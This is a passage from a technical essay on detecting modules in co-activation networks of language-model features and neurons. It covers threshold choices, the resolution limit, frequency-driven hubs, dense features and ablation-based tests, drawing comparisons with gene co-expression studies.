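This disagreement hardly matters for module detection, because the fit concerns only how many links each node has, whereas modules depend on which nodes those links connect. If we kept every gene's connectivity but reassigned its partners at random, R² would stay the same and the modules would disappear. A high R² is weak evidence even about connectivity, since the user chose β to obtain it.

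The choice of β greatly changes the relative strength of links. In an unsigned network, a correlation of 0.9 gives a link 34 times as strong as a correlation of 0.5 when β is 6, and about 1,157 times as strong when β is 12. The β values in published gene studies differ by more than a factor of two. *Exploring the roles of genes associated with leukocyte transendothelial migration*, a 2026 study of liver cirrhosis, used 5, while *Decoding atherosclerosis through lactylation* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 19. In an unsigned network, those values would give ratios of about 19 and 71,000.

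Minimum module size and merging threshold also vary between studies. The cirrhosis study required at least 30 genes per module and merged modules whose profiles correlated above 0.75. Ma and colleagues required at least 60 genes. *Gene co-expression network analysis in human spinal cord* (2021) tried 18 combinations of three minimum sizes, three merging heights and two settings for how finely to split the tree, then chose a minimum of 100 genes and a merging correlation of 0.9 "by visual inspection". *Sex chromosome gene expression associated with vocal learning following hormonal manipulation*, a 2025 study of zebra finches, also chose a minimum of 100, because smaller minimums put more genes into modules but produced some modules that mostly described a single bird's sample.

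This isn't evidence that the researchers made mistakes, because tissues and sample sizes differ and the rule for β is supposed to adapt to them. But someone who reads that cirrhotic livers have 19 modules can't tell how many of them would still appear with a power of 8.

### Cut-offs and the largest group

*Introduction to correlation networks* notes that there is no consensus on how to choose a hard cut-off, although the results are often sensitive to it.

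Clarke and colleagues found that Jaccard similarity gave most features a very large number of weak links, so they used a binary search to choose a similarity cut-off based on the size of the largest cluster. The search raises the cut-off if the largest connected group has more than 200 features, lowers it otherwise, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps.

Some limit like this is hard to avoid because connected groups can grow suddenly. If 16,384 features were linked at random, the largest group would stay tiny until the features averaged one link each. At an average of 1.5 links, it would contain about 58% of the features. Real networks won't follow these numbers exactly, but a slightly lower cut-off can still merge many small clusters into one enormous one.

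The drawback of the search is that the densest part of the network sets the cut-off for the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, many features fired together on the special token that opens a text, so the search produced a very high cut-off. Clarke and colleagues fixed this by ignoring special tokens. A less obvious dense group, such as features for a licence notice that appears in thousands of files, could raise the cut-off unnoticed.

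The search can also give each dictionary a different cut-off. This complicates the finding that clusters shrink as dictionaries grow, since a higher cut-off would also shrink them. But the trend is probably real, because unusually frequent co-activation also became less common in larger dictionaries, and Clarke and colleagues measured that before applying any cut-off.

Cut-offs cause more trouble when comparing two networks, for example one from ordinary conversations and one from conversations in which a model misbehaves. If both networks have the same cut-off, the one with stronger correlations overall gets more links, and extra links alone can produce larger modules and shorter paths. If each network is instead limited to its strongest 1% of links, the one with weaker correlations includes more links that may be noise. Neuroscientists have both problems when they compare the brains of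 patients and healthy people.

Persistent homology, a method from topology, offers a way around the problem by looking at every cut-off. It lowers the cut-off gradually and records when each group forms and when it merges with another. In the earlier four-feature example, the first three features form a group at a correlation of 0.9, and the fourth joins at 0.5. A group that lasts over such a wide range doesn't depend on one particular cut-off. The power β doesn't affect the order in which groups form and merge, because raising correlations to a power doesn't change their ranking. However, a single strong link can still join two groups with this method.

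### Significant links can be very weak

A cut-off based on statistical significance may seem less arbitrary, but with enough data almost any real association will pass it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues, is a useful example because it used 10 million prompts. They linked two neurons if both were among the most influential on at least five of the same prompts and the number of joint appearances had a z-score of at least 8. The z-score is

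z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where the last two quantities describe what would happen if the neurons appeared independently.

Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of the prompts. We would expect them to appear together 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31, so about 1,250 joint appearances are enough for a z-score of 8. The phi coefficient is then only about 0.0025. If one neuron is present, the chance that the other is present rises from 1% to 1.25%.

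In general, for N samples,

φ ≈ z / √N

With 135 mice, a z-score of 8 would require a correlation of about 0.69. The same z-score therefore indicates a strong relationship in the mouse data but a very weak one in the prompt data.

The strict threshold is still useful because the network covers 30 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 92 billion pairs, and a z-score threshold of 8 excludes nearly all chance findings even among that many. The minimum of five joint appearances is for very rare neurons, which can get a high z-score from a single coincidence. For example, two neurons that each appear on 100 prompts and coincide once have a z-score of about 32.

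Shilov and colleagues rely on clustering, rather than this threshold, to select strong relationships. They group the neurons with the fixed-γ version of Leiden, which favours groups whose average link exceeds γ. Their links are z-scores, so γ is in the same units. At γ = 256, the average pair in a group has a phi of at least about 0.08. If two neurons each appear on 1% of prompts, a phi of 0.08 means that the chance of one appearing rises from 1% to about 9% when the other is present.

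However, this makes the resolution depend on the amount of data. With 40 million prompts, the same relationships would have twice the z-scores, and γ = 256 would correspond to a phi of only 0.04. Anyone who repeated the analysis on more text without adjusting γ would tend to get larger groups, even if the model hadn't changed.

### No single resolution finds everything

Modularity, the more common score for Leiden, also depends on the size of the network. Under the formula given earlier, merging modules A and B improves the score if the total strength of the links between them exceeds

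γ K_A K_B / 2m

where K_A and K_B are the summed connectivities of their members and 2m is the summed connectivity of the whole network. Adding more features elsewhere increases 2m, which lowers the bar for merging A and B. Network scientists call this the resolution limit.

A hypothetical network has n groups of five features, arranged in a ring. Each feature has a link of strength 1 to each of the other four in its group, and a single link of strength 1 joins each pair of neighbouring groups. Each group has a summed connectivity of 22, so 2m = 22n, and merging two neighbours improves the score if 1 > 22γ/n. At γ = 1, the algorithm should keep the groups apart in a ring of 20 groups but merge neighbours in a ring of 30.

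A higher γ would keep the small groups apart, but it would also break up larger modules. Suppose a dictionary contains 3,200 of these groups and one module of 400 features, each linked to 40 of the others. Keeping the small groups apart requires a γ of about 179, but cutting the large module in half improves the score once γ exceeds about 5.4, so no value of γ recovers both.

A fixed γ avoids the dependence on network size, but it still applies the same density standard to every group. To measure how much this matters, Shilov and colleagues tried 14 resolutions and calculated the share of new prompts on which at least one group passed their causal tests for at least one layer.

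| Resolutions used | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Best single resolution (256) | 5.7% |
| Best pair (128 and 512) | 8.1% |
| Best six (32 to 1,024) | 10.3% |
| All 14 | 10.4% |

A researcher using only the best single resolution would have missed almost half of the prompts that the method can cover. The best pair of resolutions doesn't include that resolution, presumably because a coarser and a finer grouping complement each other better.

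Pooling also gives useless groups more chances to pass, so some of the increase could be luck, but two results suggest that most of it is not. The last eight resolutions added many more groups but hardly any coverage. In a smaller experiment that also pooled resolutions, groups with shuffled members covered about 3% of prompts, while the real groups covered about 10%.

The expected link in the modularity formula is another setting. *Introduction to correlation networks* explains that kᵢkⱼ/2m is a poor expectation for correlations because it assumes that links can vary independently, and correlations cannot. A better null model uses the correlations that noise and a trend common to all nodes would produce. In recordings from the biological clock of mice, this null model separated an inner and an outer population of neurons that ordinary modularity and a global cut-off had both failed to find.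 The two populations were negatively correlated once the common trend was removed. Sparse features may benefit less from it because they rarely have noticeable negative correlations.

### How biologists have compared methods

Biologists have so far tested module detection on a larger scale than interpretability researchers have. In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018) ran 42 methods on nine data sets from bacteria, yeast, humans and simulations. For most of the data sets, they could compare the results with modules derived from known regulatory networks, which record which genes control which others. They tuned each method on one data set and scored it on another, so that a method could not do well merely because its settings suited one data set.

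The best methods did not divide genes into separate groups at all. They decomposed the expression table into a sum:

x(g, s) ≈ Σₖ a(g, k) m(k, s)

Here m(k, s) is the activity of component k in sample s, and a(g, k) is the weight of gene g in that component. The most successful version, independent component analysis, makes the components as statistically independent as possible. A module is the set of genes with unusually large weights in one component, and a gene can belong to several modules.

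This matters for language models because WGCNA, spectral clustering and Leiden place a feature in at most one module. A feature for capital letters might be useful for names, headings and acronyms, but these methods could group it with at most one of them. Shilov and colleagues warn that this restriction can separate neurons that work together. Pooling resolutions lets their groups overlap somewhat, but each grouping still has the restriction. A sparse autoencoder is itself a decomposition of this kind, so applying a second decomposition to the feature strengths would be natural. Allowing overlap is probably not the only reason for decomposition's success, since the method also did best when the known modules did not overlap.

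Saelens and colleagues say the most important settings are those that control the number of modules. Some methods set this number automatically, for example by selecting modules that stay the same when the data is resampled, or that are compact and well separated. But methods did not need to do this to get good results, and the best decomposition methods all require the user to supply the number. So it would be unfair to dismiss the lobes that Li and colleagues found just because they specified two or three of them.

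WGCNA came twelfth of the 22 clustering methods, although the differences between the main types of clustering were small. It was also among the methods that performed almost as well with settings taken from another data set. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of m6A-modified gene signatures in lung adenocarcinoma tumorigenesis*, describe WGCNA as sensitive to the soft threshold and used another clustering method to check their modules. These findings can both be true, because two settings can produce groupings that match the known biology about equally well on average but put a particular gene in different modules. That may not matter to a biologist who wants a general map, but it does matter to someone who plans to monitor one particular module.

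The comparison also shows how hard it is to establish which modules are correct. On human data, most methods did no better than chance at recovering the known modules. Saelens and colleagues attribute this to false links in the reference networks, and they had to score the human results differently.

Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, evaluated module-finding methods without using reference modules. They organised an open competition, the DREAM challenge, in which teams submitted 75 methods for finding modules in six human networks, including one built from gene co-expression in 19,019 tissue samples. The organisers removed the gene names so that nobody could use prior knowledge. They scored the modules with 180 genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with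 a particular disease or trait. A module earned a point if its genes were significantly associated with at least one trait. The organisers kept some of the studies back for the final round so that teams could not tune their methods to them.

Methods of quite different types did about equally well, and the best ones found complementary modules. This gives some support to the idea that networks contain useful modules, but not to the idea that each network has one correct set. The rules may have contributed to this result, since they allowed only non-overlapping modules of 3 to 100 genes, so teams would have had to choose between a large module and its parts.

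The most useful lesson for language models is to score modules with a kind of data that was not used to find them. Interventions on the model are an obvious source.

### Finding the same module in new data

A researcher can also check whether a module reappears in other data. The simplest approach is to rerun the analysis on the new data and compare the groupings, but a module may then seem to disappear only because the algorithm cut the second clustering tree at a different height.

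Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, proposed statistics that avoid this problem. They keep the module's members fixed and examine the links between them in the second data set. Density statistics measure whether the members are still strongly linked to one another. Connectivity statistics measure whether the pattern of links is similar, so that pairs with strong links in the first data set tend to have strong links in the second. Comparing each statistic with its value for random groups of the same size gives a z-score, and the summary is

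Z_summary = (Z_density + Z_connectivity) / 2

Langfelder, Luo and colleagues treat a value below 2 as no evidence that the module is preserved, 2 to 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and above 10 as strong evidence. Large modules get high values more easily, much as large samples make weak correlations significant. The researchers therefore also rank modules by the observed statistics, and this ranking depends much less on module size.

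This would be easy to apply to features, as long as we use the same dictionary for both data sets. We could find modules using web pages and test them on novels or conversations. The second text should differ from the first in whatever might explain the module. If we suspect that a module merely reflects the format of recipes, we would learn little from finding it in another cookbook and more from finding it in chemistry papers.

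### Training the dictionary again

Preservation statistics need the same nodes in both networks, but two dictionaries have different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

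If each feature in a module of five had a 30% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, all five would reappear only about 0.24% of the time. Features in the same module may well reappear or disappear together, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, we can't assume that a module's exact members are a fact about the model.

A module could be more stable across dictionaries than its individual features are. One dictionary might divide base64 text into letters and digits, and another might divide it differently, but in both cases the features together would cover base64. To test this, a researcher could run two dictionaries on the same text, compute an eigengene for each module, and correlate the eigengenes across dictionaries, without having to match individual features. A module with a close counterpart in every dictionary is unlikely to be an accident of training, although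 it could still reflect a topic in the text.

### What researchers should report

Researchers who publish modules should list every setting that affects the modules, even those that seem minor. For example, Clarke and colleagues counted a GPT-2 feature as active only if its strength exceeded 1.5, and a different minimum would have changed every similarity. Reporting which other values they tried and how they chose among them is just as important. If researchers chose by looking at the modules, they should test the result on text they did not use to make the choice.

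The next step is to vary each setting and report what happens to each module. One can match a module to its closest counterpart under the new setting, then divide the number of features they share by the number found in at least one of them. If a module of 20 features shares 15 with a module of 18, the score is 15/23, or 0.65. A single agreement score for the whole grouping is not enough, because a few large modules can keep it high while the small ones change completely.

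Researchers should report a measure of each link's strength, such as phi, along with its z-score and the number of samples. They should also run the entire procedure, including the search for good settings, on suitably shuffled data, since trying enough settings can produce plausible-looking modules from noise. They should then test the modules on a different kind of text and with a dictionary trained from a new random start.

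The code and mathematics group has some of the best evidence of stability among modules found from co-activation alone, but it is far too large to be a functional unit. The small clusters that Clarke and colleagues found are more plausible candidates, but they are also the most sensitive to the choice of cut-off and dictionary.

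## Central features and merely frequent ones

Changing a setting can change which features belong to a module and which ones look central to it. Researchers who name a module after its hubs assume that the hubs matter to its function. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what they mean by "hub". A hub can be a feature that is active very often, one that still has unusually many links after correcting for how often it is active, or one whose removal greatly changes the model's output. These can all be different features. A feature that fires on half of all tokens may have no links left after that correction, and a rare feature with few links may be the only one that supplies some piece of information.

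### Correcting for frequency

Suppose we run a million tokens through a model. Feature H fires on half of them, and features A and B each fire on 1%, or 10,000 tokens. H and A are independent, so they share about 5,000 tokens. A and B share 2,000, but would share only about 100 if they were independent.

Raw counts therefore rank the meaningless link between H and A above the real one between A and B. The error grows with the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary contained another 998 features as common as A, all unrelated to one another, H's shared tokens would add up to five million and A's to about 107,000. H would look like the main hub of the network just because it fires so often.

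Jaccard similarity, phi and the z-score all put the pairs in the right order, but they correct for frequency in different ways. The last column of the table shows two unrelated features that each fire on 20% of tokens.

| | H and A | A and B | Two unrelated 20% features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected by chance | 5,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Jaccard | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
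| Phi | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| z-score | 0 | about 190 | 0 |

Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity after noticing that a few features were active on very many tokens. Jaccard similarity gives H and A a low score, but it does not subtract the overlap expected by chance, so it cannot distinguish A and B from the unrelated pair in the last column. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33, three times as much as A and B. A Jaccard network can therefore still link frequent features that are unrelated.

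Phi and the z-score subtract the overlap expected by chance. Within one corpus they rank pairs identically, because they differ only by a constant factor, here 1,000. But phi stays low when one feature is much rarer than the other. Even if A fired only on tokens where H also fired, phi for A and H would be 0.10, about half the phi for A and B.

A z-score threshold can also favour frequent features, because weak relationships between them are easier to detect. Suppose every feature fires 10% more often than usual in half of the text and 10% less often in the other half. Two otherwise unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would get a z-score of about 10, compared with 0.1 for two that each fire on 1%. A threshold of 8, which Shilov and colleagues used for neurons, would link only the frequent pair. Phi for that pair is 0.01, so requiring a higher phi would remove the link.

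Partial correlation does not solve the problem of hubs either. Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical Lasso* that a few strongly correlated variables can dominate hub scores based on the inverse covariance matrix. A dictionary with many near-duplicate features could easily contain such variables. None of these measures uses the model's output, so they can at best find well-connected features, which may or may not influence that output.

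### Genes with many known functions

Biologists have measured how much a node's general popularity can be mistaken for specific knowledge about it. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) used known gene functions from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that assigns genes to functional groups. They scored predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a ranking places a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5, and researchers in the field consider anything above 0.7 good.

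They made a single list of genes, ordered roughly by how many groups each gene belongs to, and used it to predict every function, with an average AUC of 0.90. As they point out, this is circular, because they built the list from the same catalogue they used it to predict. But the same list averaged 0.76 on 4,069 sets of disease genes from another database. For Alzheimer's disease it scored 0.78, while a strong algorithm using protein interactions scored 0.74. This may partly be because biologists study disease genes more closely and so discover more of their functions. Either way, a gene with many known functions is a good guess for almost any function. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) calls this "true, but not very helpful".

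The number of links each gene has in a network contains much the same information. Ranking genes by their number of co-expression partners, regardless of which genes those partners were, gave an average AUC of 0.58. In a network of protein interactions, the number of links alone gave 0.63, compared with 0.70 for an algorithm that used the links themselves. Guessing gives 0.50, so about two thirds of the algorithm's improvement over guessing could be achieved without knowing which proteins interact.

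Gillis and Pavlidis recommend a null model that keeps each gene's number of links but randomises its partners. They generated 1,000 such networks and compared them with the real one for two functional groups. The first group had an AUC of 0.67, which fewer than one in a thousand random networks matched. The second had a higher AUC, 0.78, but about 3.5% of random networks matched it, so there was weaker evidence that the group's specific links mattered. The same test would work for a module of features.

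Correcting the network itself was less successful. Giving every gene the same number of links would remove the visible bias, but it would also remove any real information in those numbers. A milder correction kept only links stronger than the two genes' popularity predicted. The average AUC was still 0.70, but the groups easiest to predict still tended to contain genes with unusually many or few functions.

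Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks*, looked for the links most useful for predicting gene function. They combined five yeast networks, removed each of the 72,481 links in turn, and each time tested predictions for 1,746 functional groups. On average, a group's most important link accounted for 39% of the success in predicting that group, or 24% with each link's share capped at 100%. A set of 350 links predicted function better than the other 72,131 combined.

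In mice, a network of 23 links among 45 genes scored as well as one with 4.5 million links. The researchers chose those 23 links because the genes they joined shared many known functions. The result therefore shows how little information a good score requires, but not where that information is in the real network.

Links to highly connected genes were less likely to be important. Removing half of the links, starting with those of the most connected genes, hardly affected the predictions. The main exceptions to the overall pattern were protein complexes. Their functions were easy to predict, and their members are so densely linked to one another that any single link is unlikely to have been decisive.

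Someone searching for features related to refusal could make the same mistake. If they collect every feature that co-activates with a few known refusal features, the list will probably include frequent features that would also appear on a list for cooking. Repeating the search for several unrelated subjects would show which features turn up every time. We can measure how often a feature fires, which gives us an advantage over biologists, because a gene's number of known functions depends partly on how much people have studied it. The result for protein complexes also suggests trusting modules whose members nearly all link to one another more than modules held together by a few links.

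### When hubs are worth choosing

There is still a good case for hubs within a module. *When Is Hub Gene Selection Better than Standard Meta-Analysis?* (Langfelder, Mischel and Horvath, 2013) compares the genes with the highest membership scores in one module, the genes with the most links in the whole network, and the genes chosen by standard meta-analysis, which tests each gene's association with a trait separately and combines the results across data sets.

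They used three traits, each with seven to nine data sets: survival with lung cancer, age, and cholesterol in mice. For age, they used measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, instead of gene expression. For each trait, they found modules that appeared in all the data sets and chose the one most associated with the trait. For all three traits, that module's hubs gave the lists with the clearest biological theme. The lung cancer list, for example, had an especially high proportion of genes involved in cell division. Hubs of the whole network gave the least informative lists.

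Looking for a clear theme somewhat favors hubs, because the hubs of one module are similar to one another by construction. Langfelder, Mischel and Horvath therefore also chose the top 100 genes using all but one data set and measured their correlation with the trait in the remaining one. The standard approach did better for age (average correlation around 0.4) and cholesterol (around 0.3). The module's hubs did better for lung cancer, where the correlations averaged only about 0.12.

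Their simulations suggest an explanation. Hubs are the safer choice when a trait weakly follows a whole module, because each gene's correlation with the trait is noisy but its membership score is stable. If the trait instead strongly follows a small part of the module, the hubs of the whole module are the wrong genes to choose. A researcher with only a few examples of some behaviour might therefore choose features by their membership in a relevant module, while one with plenty of examples should test each feature directly.

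A hub can also be a poor guide to what the other members add. In the module for expressions of quantity that Clarke and colleagues found, the hub helps detect that the module is active, but the other features distinguish "some of" from "all of".

None of these comparisons removed anything, and even removal can be misleading if done one node at a time. Shilov and colleagues studied a group of six neurons that helps Llama 3.1 8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removals by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from the original. With nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers switched off, the divergence was 4.56 without the group and 0.06 with all six neurons. One of the six neurons, in layer 14, lowered it to 0.68 by itself. Yet removing that neuron from the full group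 made almost no difference, because the other five compensated.

Not every group has such backups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore need to remove a hub alone and together with other members to find out whether it matters.

### Frequent nodes in language models

Researchers who group features or neurons have handled frequent nodes in several ways. Some apparent hubs are artifacts of the text format. Every text given to Gemma-2-2B starts with the same special token. No other token comes before it, so the model's activations there are always the same, and the same features fire every time.

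Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 texts. Two rare features each fire on every opening token and on 100 other tokens, but they never share any of those other tokens. Both fire on 1,000 of the 1,200 tokens where either fires, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.83. Their phi coefficient is 0.91. Correcting for frequency cannot remove this link, because the features fire together far more often than chance predicts. It disappears only if we ignore the opening token, as Clarke and colleagues did. Their GPT-2 dictionaries did not have this problem, because the people who trained them had left out the opening token.

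Shilov and colleagues used z-scores because raw counts would link any two neurons that are often influential. They also identified 17 "always on" neurons, out of about 430,000, that ranked among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They removed these neurons from the finished groups but left them switched on when testing whether a group was sufficient to preserve a prediction. So the six neurons for "an" preserved the prediction with the help of four always-on neurons. This seems a sensible way to treat nodes that many computations depend on but that belong to no particular group.

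Deng and colleagues instead removed frequent features from the network. Using activation densities from Neuronpedia, a public website about features, they kept only features active on at most 1% of tokens, the site's limit for a sparse feature. They reasoned that features active in many unrelated contexts are too generic and hard to interpret. Removing them also stops generic features from linking modules that should stay separate, such as those for "China" and "capital city".

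### What dense features do

A feature can be important even if it is hard to interpret. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues ablated high-density features, which are active on much of the text, and found that the model's output became incoherent in both grammar and meaning. They concluded that these features have essential but unexplained functions. The experiment does not show what those functions are. Ablating these features disturbs the model on much of the text, so it would be useful to compare the result with disturbances of the same size in random directions.

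Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and they mainly studied Gemma 2 2B. To check whether dense features are a by-product of training the autoencoder, they removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder still learned dense features. The density therefore seems to come from the model.

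Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, with one feature for the positive end of a line and one for the negative end. Co-activation handles these pairs badly because the two features will rarely be active on the same token. If each fires on 30% of tokens but they never fire together, phi is −0.43. A signed network would put them in different modules, although together they represent a single quantity.

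Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified functions or meanings for some dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. In layer 25, 21 dense features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Removing this pair's direction changed the uncertainty much more than removing randomly chosen features did, but the effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's last rescaling of its activations. This suggests the model uses the pair to adjust its confidence through that rescaling.

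Other pairs seem to mark whatever the current passage is about. In one text, a layer-12 pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. For several such pairs, steering towards one feature moved the model's continuation towards the topic the feature marked in that text. A language model judged which feature's examples each continuation resembled. For the casino pair, it rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 71% when they came from other texts. Such a feature may do the same job in every text even though no topic label fits it, so an analyst who relies on topics could easily dismiss it as meaningless.

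The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They tested the proposed functions of the confidence pair and the topic pairs by intervention, but identified the position features only by correlation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that highly influential features do more than help to reproduce the direction in which activations vary most. It reports on the 50 most influential features in each of nine models, and these features are not necessarily the most frequent. Removing only the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside that main direction had between 71% and 107% of the effect of removing the whole feature. The figure can exceed 100% because the effects of the parts along and outside the main direction do not simply add up.

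Frequent features may also be more fragile than rare ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes experiments that deleted some of a model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the smaller model. Rare features were much more likely to reappear than frequent ones. The paper hypothesizes that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share. A module built around frequent features might therefore need rechecking after the model is compressed.

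### Density cuts and domain filters

A density cut removes features from the co-activation network but not from the model, so the dense features that Deng and colleagues cut were still active when they ablated a module. Their modules can therefore affect the output without fully explaining how the model produces it.

The frequency cutoff can also separate related features. Among the letter features in layer 25, one that promotes tokens beginning with "T" fires on 16% of tokens, while another that promotes tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%. A limit of 1% would remove the general feature and keep the specific one, although both influence the spelling of the next word.

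Density also depends on the corpus. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found is rarely active in general text, but its density would be far above the limit in a collection of Arabic newspapers. Applying the limit there would remove one of the features most characteristic of that collection.

Winnicki and colleagues avoided this by comparing how features behave in different texts. They checked whether each feature was clearly present in their biology textbook, more typical of that book than of the history and geology textbooks, or concentrated in particular chapters or sections. Features that looked promising on any of these counts got a closer review before the network was built. In that review, the researchers compared passages from the different books to check that each feature's proposed meaning was visible in the biology text, belonged to the subject, and was distinctive.

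Comparing how often a feature fires in different books can give the opposite result to a density cut. Suppose a feature for cell membranes fires on 3% of the tokens in the biology book and almost never in the other two. A density cut that removes features firing on more than 1% of the biology book's tokens would remove it, but the comparison would keep it. A feature for references to figures might fire on 0.5% of the tokens in all three books. It would pass the density cut and should fail the comparison.

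Domain filtering tends to discard features that biology shares with other subjects, such as a feature for cause and effect, even if the model can't explain biology without them. The results also depend on the contrast text, since a feature for fossils looks more specific to biology next to a history book than next to a geology book. To find the features behind a behaviour instead of a subject, a researcher would need contrast texts that cover the same subjects but lack the behaviour. Otherwise the filter could keep features that merely reflect what the texts are about.

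## Tests that intervene on a module

Correlations cannot show that a module affects the output as a unit, even if a researcher chooses settings carefully and corrects for frequent features. To test this, the researcher has to change the module, run the model again, and rule out other reasons the output might have changed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A module is necessary for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour when the module is removed. It is sufficient if the model keeps the behaviour when comparable parts are removed but the module is left in place. It is specific if removing it harms that behaviour much more than unrelated behaviours. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, ablation suggests necessity for the texts tested, and steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context. Both can push activations into states that ordinary text never produces,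 so an effect may have little to do with the module's function.

A control group helps to allow for this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares removing a chosen group with removing a random group of the same size and the same mix of parts:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the chosen group) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 80% with the random group removed and 40% with the chosen group removed, the necessity is (80 − 40)/90, or about 0.44. The ten-point drop from removing the random group is the effect of removing that many parts of any kind.

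One random group is not a sufficient control for a test that removes a module. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes removing chosen attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, and comparing the effect with that of removing each of ten random groups from the same layers. In one case, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Removing the random groups lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a fall of 73 points to a rise of 1. A researcher who tested only one random group could have concluded either that the chosen heads were crucial or that they mattered less than random ones.

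In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used half of the examples to choose the five heads in GPT-2 Small that mattered most for repeating a word from earlier in the text. Huang then tested them on the other half, using 1,000 random draws of heads for comparison. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. The effect was clearly real, but it may not have been specific to copying. When Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic questions, about 8% of the random groups looked at least as specific as the chosen one, and about 27% did in a larger repeat.

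He measured log-probability because accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so intervening on a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. It got none of the arithmetic right, so accuracy there could not fall. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example with dictionary features that each fire for a particular person's name. Ablating one of them reduced the correct name's lead over the alternative by 0.67 on prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. But the model still chose the correct name on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were ablated together, so the features contribute to the answer without being necessary for it.

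Whether a feature looks necessary may depend on which autoencoder it comes from. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire on only one token in the model's vocabulary. Deleting such a feature usually lowered the model's score for that token. With one family of autoencoders, however, the token returned to within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time, so something else in the model made up for most of the loss.

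Specificity is harder to achieve than necessity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, groups of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were necessary for most of the six tasks, but removing another task's group did nearly as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. Groups of individual neurons were much more specific but less consistent across a task's examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of those found for any one example. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that groups of dictionary features are not both specific and consistent either.

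For some labels, a researcher can predict where a module should have no effect. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets two requirements for features thought to detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them should affect the model's handling of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating an equal number of random features does, and it should have almost no effect on its handling of well-formed sentences. The second requirement rules out features whose removal makes the model worse at English in general.

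### Removing and amplifying co-activation modules

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of co-activation modules in a language model. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the capital, currency and language of ten countries, to translate eleven English words into Spanish, French and German, and to transform eight verbs in five ways, such as giving the antonym or the past tense. The model answered every question correctly.

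Each prompt began with a few worked examples. For instance, a question about China's capital followed three sentences giving the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The researchers built a separate network for each prompt, with a correlation cut-off of 0.9, and took its connected components as modules.

They then ablated the modules one at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three modules had a much larger effect than the rest. On the prompt about China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating either the China module or the capital-city module made the model lose the part of the question named by that module's label. Without the China module, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Without the capital-city module, its top answer was "the", at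 12%, followed by "China" and "Beijing".

To steer the model, the researchers ablated a module that matched the prompt and amplified one that did not. When they ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module on a question about China's language, the model answered "English" with a probability of 71%, and its next most likely answer was Yoruba. The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the modules and had no worked examples, so the modules had to work on new text. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified modules.

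| What the steering changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

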